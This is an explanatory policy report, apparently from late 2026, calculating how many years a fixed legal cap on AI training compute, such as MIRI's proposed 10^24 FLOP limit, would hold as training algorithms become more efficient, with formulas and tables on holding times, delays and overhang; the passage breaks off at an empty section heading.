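# How many years a fixed cap on AI training compute would hold as algorithms improve

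## What is a training-compute cap, and why do better algorithms weaken it?

A training-compute cap is a fixed legal limit on how much computation may be used in one training run, the process that produces an AI model. Its advocates mainly fear that systems far more capable than today's would escape human control, and they want to keep development below that level until someone knows how to build such systems safely. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find and count, so a limit on computation looks easier to enforce than a limit on ability. But the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and assemble better data. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models each year. How long it holds depends on how far it starts below the computation used for the largest models and how fast the methods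 improve.

### How to count a training run

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with pre-training, in which a computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this across trillions of pieces of text. Post-training is any later training, for example to make the model follow instructions or work through a problem in steps.

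Training consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with fractional parts. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter per piece of text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion pieces of text takes about 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic), a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Inspectors can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the seconds they ran.

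Both methods work before the run starts, which is the main reason to regulate compute. Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists. Compute is a usable stand-in because models trained with more of it generally perform better, "with occasional surprising leaps", as Pistillo and colleagues put it. They add that regulators can verify the amount of compute after training, and that a rule based on it spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford runs costing millions of dollars. But compute tracks capability only loosely, and only while methods and data stay the same.

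### What better methods do to a fixed number

The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in one year. If it is 3×, a figure many authors start from, a capability that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods will need 3 × 10^24 in a year and 10^24 in two.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a run uses compute C and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of m each year, the run's effective compute t years after the reference date is C × m^t. A cap limits C but not m^t, so effective compute can keep growing as algorithms improve.

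These quantities multiply, so they are easier to work with in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A yearly multiplier of 10× is one order of magnitude a year, and 3× is a little under half of one (own arithmetic). The gap is the ratio between the compute a capability needs with today's methods and the compute the cap allows. The holding time is the number of years until a run at the cap reaches that capability. In the example, the gap is 9 and the holding time is two years. The holding time overstates the delay a cap causes, since part of that time might have passed before the capability arrived even without a cap. If a capability would take two years to arrive without a cap and five years with one, the cap delays it by three years.

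The example also assumes that a model with the capability in question already exists. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to repeat what some model has already done, while frontier progress is the gain from better methods in reaching what no model has done. Under a cap set below the largest existing models, developers spend the early years using smaller runs to reproduce the results of larger ones. They know the target is attainable and can measure how near they are. Once a capped run equals the best model from before the cap, any further advance depends on frontier progress, which may not proceed at the same speed. The usual 3× figure describes the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability, so it is evidence about catch-up progress, and applying it to frontier progress is an extra assumption.

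### The MIRI draft agreement

Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting and risk assessment, not to cap the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York do so above 10^26 FLOP.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) give the most fully specified proposal for an actual cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces the following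 rules.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring, listed techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Use of models that predate the agreement | Free to continue |

The definitions close some loopholes. "Training run" covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers must count operations either in the number format they used or as the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total. Any further training of an older model counts as post-training, so nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve a large model that predates the agreement. The document contradicts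 itself about runs in the middle band. The article on training requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while the commentary describes "reporting but not approval". MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, follows the article.

To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities. If each chip ran without pause at its rated 990 trillion operations a second, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At half that speed, which is closer to what chips achieve in practice, they would take about two weeks and four years (own arithmetic). Someone hiding a cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the cap only by running it for years.

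### Why 10^24?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares its cap with two models that it regards as near the frontier of the time: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. The largest models exceed the cap by more. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, so the cap allows less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

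MIRI wants the world to have the most capable AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and concedes that a cap set too low would forgo a great deal of value. It still proposes such a low cap because of uncertainty about where the danger begins: "How high is too high? Unfortunately, nobody knows." It is also unknown how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself.

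Scaling laws are regularities that let companies predict a large model's performance from small experiments. MIRI gives two reasons why they don't help much in estimating how long a cap would hold. First, they relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, and nobody can reliably convert that error into real-world abilities. Second, they assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

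Models at the time seemed close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI development. MIRI concludes that AI development should slow down, because we know there is danger ahead but not how close it is.

This is a good argument for a low cap, but a much weaker one for 10^24 FLOP in particular, since the same ignorance would support 10^23. The team calls its numbers a best guess and acknowledges that the cap is a gamble, since it works only if 10^24 FLOP, used with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, is too little to train a superintelligence. Practical considerations favor a higher cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to spot than one of 10^24 on 1,000, and a threshold low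 enough to catch hobbyists by accident would be a nuisance.

The cap's margin against the two comparison models has already shrunk, and it could be gone by the time the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined that would be one to two years after the proposal. If algorithms keep improving at 3× a year, a run at the cap would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the team chose the number (own arithmetic). Both comparison models fall inside that range. The team expects the true rate to be much faster than 3×.

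How much this matters depends on which of two aims MIRI distinguishes the cap is meant to serve. Somebody worried about lost jobs might want no new model ever to exceed the best existing one, and that cap fails as soon as catch-up is complete. The MIRI team wants to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is some way above the present frontier. A cap with that aim would still be useful for a while as the frontier advances, but nobody can say how long without guessing where the danger starts. The team recommends staying below the frontier because it cannot make that guess with confidence.

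### The cap is only half of the proposal

Scher and colleagues do not expect a compute limit to last by itself. They reason that because the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the chip cluster that inspectors must watch, until eventually ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They think any verification scheme short of a draconian one would last "a few years". Progress can also come in sudden jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A successor to deep learning might need far less compute than anything in use now and might arrive with little warning.

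So the draft also restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically reduce the compute they need, along with work on new chip designs and methods for spreading training across scattered sites. Inspectors would check that runs in the middle band use only techniques from an approved list. In the terms above, the draft fixes C with the cap and tries to push m down towards 1 with the research rules. It also lets the coalition's technical body change the thresholds, with emergency changes taking effect immediately for thirty days. The fixed-cap calculation assumes that governments adopt the cap without the research rules and then never change it.

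In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still call the agreement technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could hurt it. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### Proposals in autumn 2026

Limits on AI had entered mainstream politics by then, but none of the prominent proposals from governments and laboratories set a maximum number of FLOP for a training run, though a bill in some legislature may have. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the closest measure, a US Commerce Department rule of 16 November that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule does not limit the size of a training run. At their rated speed, 760 H100s would finish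 a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days (own arithmetic). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, and the agreement on AI that the US Treasury Secretary singled out afterwards concerned human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Larsen and Dean (2026), researchers outside the laboratories, propose a different kind of limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to shift compute away from capabilities research and cap that research at 15% of their total compute. A single training run could still be any size that fits within that share.

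Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and asks for legislation to slow it instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, with regulators blocking the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He does not propose values for the thresholds.

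OpenAI suggested on 30 November that the industry set common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. Under such a limit, better algorithms would let developers reach the permitted perplexity with less compute, but not go past it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would then accumulate methods they had discovered but could not use. Others might steal these methods, or they could produce a sudden leap if the limit were relaxed. Under a FLOP cap, by contrast, developers can use many of those methods immediately to train better models without exceeding the legal maximum.

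## How long until a capped run matches today's largest models?

Suppose that training today's largest model takes F operations and that a law caps new runs at C. With today's methods a capped run falls short by a factor of F/C, which is the gap. Researchers keep improving their methods, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of m each year. After one year a developer can match the large model with F/m operations, after two years with F/m^2 and after t years with F/m^t. A capped run draws level once that requirement has fallen to the cap:

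F / m^t = C, and therefore m^t = F / C

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives t × log m = log(F/C), and dividing by log m leaves

holding time = log(gap) / log(efficiency multiplier)

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the result. In base 10, the numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude that researchers gain each year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is 2.70 orders of magnitude below a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, researchers gain 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 2.70 / 0.477, or about 5.7 years (own arithmetic).

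The formula assumes that m stays constant from year to year, that new methods help small runs as much as large ones, and that research continues at its old pace under the cap. Each assumption is open to doubt, but the simple formula is the place to start.

### How large is the largest run?

Legislators choose C, but F has to be estimated, because developers often reveal too little to calculate it directly. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI carried out that run to produce Grok 4 in 2025. xAI's previous model, Grok 3, was the first that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

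These estimates vary in quality. Epoch can calculate a model's training compute if it knows the chips and the length of the run, or the number of parameters and the amount of data. It classes its figure for Grok 3 as high-precision. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative because it rests on what Anthropic probably spent on earlier models. For some other models, Epoch infers compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in F would change the holding time by about 0.7 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, or 0.3 years at 10× (own arithmetic).

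Reasoning models spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, so their test scores reflect more than their training, and Epoch does not use those scores to estimate their training compute. This makes training compute hard to estimate for the closed models of 2026, since their makers keep the parameters private. These models include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability index in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One writer on an online forum estimates from the hardware available that Anthropic probably trained another of these models, Mythos 5, with about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

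Press figures allow a rough estimate of the compute used to train an earlier version of Astra. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, rated at about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and they ran at half that speed, the run used between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If they were the older H100s, it used between 4 and 5 × 10^26, no more than Grok 4 (own arithmetic). The reported cost of 500 million to a billion dollars doesn't help identify the chips, because it comes from multiplying the same number of chips and days by an hourly price.

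Two other figures suggest a higher estimate for today's largest training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 operations. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At half speed it could perform nearly 6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days (own arithmetic), though nobody has reported such a run. But according to an Epoch AI newsletter, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

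The largest training run to date probably used between 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a few times 10^27. The lower figure is safer to calculate with because it is Epoch's estimate for a named model, while the higher figures rest on informal guesses and extrapolation. If the largest run actually used more, the cap would hold somewhat longer than calculated. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would add 1.5 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, and 0.7 years if they improve 10× a year (own arithmetic).

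Grok 4 is easier to match than a new run of the same size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI trained it with 2025 methods, and progress since then has reduced the compute needed to match it. If about a year of progress has passed, a capped run should match Grok 4 about a year sooner than it matches the new run.

### Holding times for three caps

The table shows how many years it would take for a capped run to match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run that uses today's methods. All values are this report's own calculations from the formula, with a constant multiplier.

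| Cap (FLOP) | Gap | 2× a year | 3× | 6× | 10× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The rates are illustrative, but people who study the question consider most of this range possible. The Epoch AI newsletter guesses 10× a year and says anything from 2× to 50× would be unsurprising.

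MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold for about 1.5 to 9 years. The other two caps in the table are thresholds already in law, although crossing them only triggers legal duties. If the European Union banned runs above its 10^25 threshold, a permitted run would match today's largest in 3.6 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, and in 1.7 years at 10× a year. A ban at 10^26, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would hold for 2.3 years at the slowest rate in the table and less than five months at the fastest. Many companies would also have passed that threshold before the ban began. Extrapolating from its database, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

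Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress affects the holding time more than the choice among these caps does. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 multiplies the holding time by a little under four, while lowering the rate from 60× to 2× multiplies it by almost six, whatever the cap. The lowest cap in the table holds for about as long at 60× as the highest does at 3×.

### What a lower cap buys

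Making the cap ten times lower adds the time researchers need to make algorithms ten times more efficient. That is 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 1.0 at 10× and 0.6 at 60× (own arithmetic). The added time is the same whether the cap drops from 10^26 to 10^25 or from 10^24 to 10^23, though each such step removes nine tenths of the compute that developers could still use.

A cap must therefore be extremely low to hold for long. To keep capped runs below today's largest for ten years if algorithms improve 3× a year, governments would have to set the cap at about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires anyone to report a run. At 10× a year, they would have to set it at 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in under a minute at its rated speed (own arithmetic). No government could enforce a cap that low, and it would ban a vast amount of harmless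 computing, so no workable fixed cap would hold for a decade if progress is anywhere near 10× a year.

### What a late start costs

Training methods improve whether or not a cap is in force. If they become 3× more efficient each year, a developer will be able to match today's largest run with 10^24 FLOP in 5.7 years, whether governments adopt the cap tomorrow or in four years. Each year of negotiation therefore leaves one less year in which the cap keeps new runs below today's frontier.

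If a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect one to two years from now, as MIRI assumes, it would give 3.7 to 4.7 years of protection if algorithms improve 3× a year, and 0.7 to 1.7 years at 10×. At 60×, it would give half a year after a one-year delay and none after a two-year delay, because 10^24 FLOP would by then be more than enough to match today's largest run (own arithmetic). Negotiators could recover the lost time by dividing the cap by the annual multiplier once for each year of delay. After two years, the cap would have to start at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 3× a year, or 10^22 at 10×.

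Another way of counting makes delaying the cap look helpful, because companies can keep training larger models until it begins, which widens the gap between the cap and the best existing model. If the largest runs keep growing 5× a year for two more years, they will reach 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. With algorithms improving 3× a year, a capped run would then need 8.6 years from the start of the agreement to match them, compared with 5.7 years if the cap began now (own arithmetic).

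Those extra years help little if the concern is what the models can do. During the two-year wait, the largest run grows 25-fold and methods improve 9-fold, so companies end up with models that have 225 times the effective compute of today's largest (own arithmetic). MIRI's draft would let them keep using those models. The cap takes longer to become obsolete only because more capable systems already exist when it starts. A better way to compare an early cap with a late one is to choose one level of capability and find the date when a legal run could reach it under each cap.

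### A cap that falls every year

Governments could lower the cap to offset improvements in methods. The effective compute of a run at the cap is C × m^t, so to keep it constant they would have to divide C by m every year. A cap that began at 10^24 would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after a year at 3×, to 10^23 after a year at 10× and to 1.7 × 10^22 after a year at 60×. It would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years at 3×, 2.0 years at 10× and 1.1 years at 60× (own arithmetic).

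Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was among the first to publicly propose a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the following years as training algorithms became more efficient. He made the proposal in a March 2023 Time article that argued for shutting down large training runs worldwide. He did not specify a starting level or how fast the cap should fall. MIRI's later draft relies more on restricting research.

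Once a falling cap reaches about 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's band of permitted but supervised runs is gone, and lowering the cap further would mean policing small companies, universities and eventually individuals. If the cap fell 10× a year, governments would after only two years have to decide whether to lower it further.

Governments would also have to keep lowering the number of chips that people may own without supervision. MIRI's draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and today those chips would need about two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve 3× a year, in two years the same chips could achieve the same result in 81 days. To keep the training time at two years, governments would then have to lower the limit to fewer than two H100s (own arithmetic).

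Inspectors of supervised runs would reject new algorithms, so anyone who had one would have an incentive to stay below 10^22 FLOP, where there are no inspectors. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that illicit research will never make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence. The cap is 100 times higher, so if secret research went as fast as open research, an unsupervised run with new methods would match a run at the cap with old methods after the same 4.2, 2.0 or 1.1 years (own arithmetic). Secret research would presumably be much slower, since few people could take part and they would have little compute to test their ideas.

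### Why 16 chips would not need 1,981 years

In an online discussion of MIRI's proposal, one reader objected that the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s was too strict. The reader assumed that the largest training runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that each chip performs half of its rated 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second and take 1,981 years to match one of those runs. Since current models had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought a limit would be strict enough if an unmonitored cluster took about 50 years to reach their level. Allowing for better methods to cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the reader concluded that governments could permit 64 chips.

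The reader divided correctly but counted the tenfold improvement in algorithms only once, as the total for the whole period. Researchers achieve a tenfold improvement in 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, and in one year if they improve 10×. Another participant pointed out that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years. A coauthor of the proposal replied to the reader that H100s run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use. That only halves the 1,981 years.

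If methods improve every year, nobody with 16 chips would start the run now. Someone who waits s years before starting needs only 1,981/m^s years for the run itself, so the result arrives after

s + 1,981 / m^s years

Waiting longer brings the finish date forward as long as it shortens the run by more than the extra wait. The total time, including the wait, is shortest when the run lasts 1/ln(m) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. When m is 3, the run lasts 11 months and the fastest plan is to wait seven years before starting it. Epoch AI has used similar reasoning to estimate how long a frontier training run can sensibly last, taking into account cheaper chips and growing budgets as well as better algorithms. The table compares the resulting times with the reader's assumption. The times are this report's own calculations, which assume that the chips run at half speed and the method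 doesn't change during a run.

| Unmonitored cluster | Tenfold improvement in total | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 198 years | 7.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 64 H100s | 50 years | 6.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |

Compounding shortens the wait from two centuries to less than a decade. It also makes the number of chips matter much less. Using four times as many shortens the wait by 148 years under the reader's assumption, but by only a little over one year at 3×.

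Another objection in the same discussion was that 16 chips don't have enough memory for a frontier training run. That is a serious obstacle today, but it would matter much less after seven years of progress at 3× a year. The 11-month run would then take about 2.3 × 10^23 operations (own arithmetic), less than a quarter of MIRI's cap, and a run of that size normally produces a much smaller model that needs less memory.

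The reader's figure of 50 years could still be right if the agreement worked as MIRI intends. A tenfold improvement over 50 years is less than 5% a year (own arithmetic), so permitting 64 chips would be reasonable if the restrictions on research nearly halted progress.

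## How much later would a new capability arrive than without the cap?

To find how long a cap delays a capability, we calculate when the capability would arrive with and without the cap, then take the difference.

Let R be the compute that a capability needs with today's methods, and suppose that R is larger than F, today's largest run. Under a cap C, developers must wait until better methods have brought the requirement down to C. That is the same calculation as for matching today's largest model, with R in place of F:

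years with the cap = log(R / C) / log(m)

Without a cap, developers approach the target from both sides. Better methods lower the requirement to R/m^t after t years, while companies make their largest run g times bigger each year, so that it reaches F × g^t. The two meet when (m × g)^t = R/F, which gives

years without the cap = log(R / F) / log(m × g)

A cap therefore delays developers in two ways. It reduces their compute from F to C and removes g, so they have to close a larger gap with better methods alone. Both formulas use the same m, although research might slow down under a cap. They also apply m to a capability that no model has reached, where the evidence for m is weaker.

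### A capability that needs 10^28 FLOP

This example assumes R = 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the largest known training run. The number is a placeholder, because nobody knows how much compute any particular dangerous ability requires.

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers have to close a 10,000-fold gap to reach a capability that requires 10^28 FLOP with current methods. If methods improve 3× a year, this takes 8.4 years. Without the cap, developers start from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the gap is only 20-fold. If the largest runs also grow 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and the capability arrives after 1.1 years. By then the requirement has fallen to 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP and the largest run has grown to the same size. The cap therefore delays the capability by 7.3 years. These figures and the values below are this report's own calculations.

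| Efficiency multiplier | Years with the cap | Years without it | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.4 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| 10× | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 60× | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the delay nearly as much as it affects the holding time, because the time without a cap is short at every rate in the table. If the largest run to date actually used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the delay at a rate of 3× would be 0.6 years longer.

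A cap delays distant capabilities more than near ones. If algorithms improve 3× a year, making R ten times larger adds 2.1 years to the wait with the cap but only 0.9 without it, so the delay grows by 1.2 years. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the delay grows by 0.4 years.

The cap also has to start before an uncapped run reaches the capability, which in this example takes 1.1 years at 3× or 0.8 years at 10×. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after the proposal. If the cap starts a month before the uncapped run would reach the capability, the delay is still the full 7.3 or 3.2 years, because a capped run reaches it on the same day as it would have under an earlier cap. A cap that starts a month too late doesn't delay that capability, but it could still delay more advanced ones.

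### How fast are the largest runs growing?

The 5× figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the average since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. It is less informative about the past two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there are few data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

The available estimates for 2026 suggest slower growth. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell chips, the run used 2 to 2.6 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out a little over a year earlier. The forum estimate for Mythos 5 is 2.6 times Grok 4's compute (own arithmetic). Some company may have trained a larger model without revealing it.

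The best models have not always used the most training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of at most 1.6× a year (own arithmetic). OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. New post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and companies preferred to expand post-training while it was still cheap. Epoch expected this to last not much more than a year, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. After that, the old trend would probably return.

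METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. Capabilities at Anthropic had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Companies have been acquiring enough chips for much larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. These figures cover all the compute the companies use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and experiments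 use much of the rest.

Growth of 5× a year may not last long, partly because some of it came from longer training runs, whose duration has increased about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6× a year (own arithmetic), unless companies used more chips to compensate.

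Companies will also find it harder to outgrow the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world builds chips and data centers. To sustain 4× growth a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI.

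Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. On that estimate, OpenAI would get a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of around 2030. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2× a year. OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than that, so longer lead times have yet to slow the company down. Epoch also thought training runs might keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

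Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which also gives the estimate for Mythos 5, projects that the largest training runs will use 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. By my arithmetic, that would be growth of 3.9× a year until 2028 and 2.2× a year from then to 2031. The projection depends on many assumptions about future chips, but Epoch's work also predicts that growth will slow in the next few years.

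### What slower growth does to the delay

A cap causes less delay if the largest runs would have grown more slowly without it. At g = 2 and 3× algorithmic progress a year, an uncapped developer would reach the placeholder capability in 1.7 years instead of 1.1, so the delay falls from 7.3 years to 6.7. The table gives the delay in years for three growth rates (own arithmetic).

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | 3× | 10× | 60× |
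|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 2× | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| None | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The bottom row contains the same numbers as the holding times for matching today's largest run. If the largest runs would not have grown without the cap, capped and uncapped developers improve at the same speed, and the capped ones stay behind by the time algorithmic progress takes to make up the factor of 500 between F and C. The delay then does not depend on R. Growth in the largest runs can only add to that delay.

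The delay in this example doesn't depend much on g. At 3× algorithmic progress, going from 5× growth to none shortens the delay by 1.6 years, while going from 3× to 60× algorithmic progress shortens it by more than five years. A slowdown in growth that starts in 2028 or later would hardly change the delay, since the uncapped run would have reached the capability by about then. Growth matters more for distant capabilities. For one that needs 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, the delay at 3× algorithmic progress would be 9.8 years with 5× growth and 8.3 years with 2× growth (own arithmetic).

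### If governments lift the cap

All of these delays are based on the cap staying in force until a legal training run reaches the capability. If governments lift the cap earlier, companies can combine several years of better methods with chips the law had kept them from using for large runs, which may shorten the delay.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, calls this an overhang in *Cruxes for overhang*. An overhang exists to the extent that leading companies could quickly improve their systems, especially by using more training compute, if they wanted to and were free to. In AI forecasting, the word can also mean a stock of computers that could run many copies of a powerful system as soon as somebody developed the software, as in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*.

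Suppose methods improve 3× a year and governments lift a cap of 10^24 FLOP after four years. If companies go straight back to runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the first one has an effective compute of 4 × 10^28 FLOP, four times what the placeholder capability needs. If preparing and training that model takes six months, the capability arrives 4.5 years after the cap began, a delay of 3.4 years. If companies instead have to work up from 10^24 FLOP, with runs growing 5× a year, the capability arrives after 5.8 years, a delay of 4.7 years. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for 10× a year and a cap lifted after two years (own arithmetic).

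| What happens to the cap | Delay at 3×, lifted after 4 years | Delay at 10×, lifted after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Governments lift it and runs grow 5× a year from 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Governments lift it and companies return to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six months | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |

A fast return also means a sudden jump. Under MIRI's draft, after four years of algorithms improving 3× a year, the best model in use would still predate the agreement. The first large run after the cap would have 81 times that model's effective compute, an increase that would otherwise take 1.6 years at 15× a year (own arithmetic). AI Impacts considers such a jump worse than the same progress spread over time. Safety researchers learn most when they have powerful models to study, so losing the last years before dangerous systems would set them back most,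 and governments would have less time to adapt.

The group says a cap would lead to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. Governments must suddenly reverse the cap or developers must evade it, and developers must be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. If a cap is permanent and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what companies could do with more compute.

The cap could end suddenly if the law expired without renewal, courts struck it down, or a government repealed it for fear that a rival country was pulling ahead. AI Impacts calls a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. If governments instead lifted the cap because someone had learned to build superintelligence safely, as MIRI hopes, a fast catch-up would be much less alarming.

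### How quickly could companies catch up?

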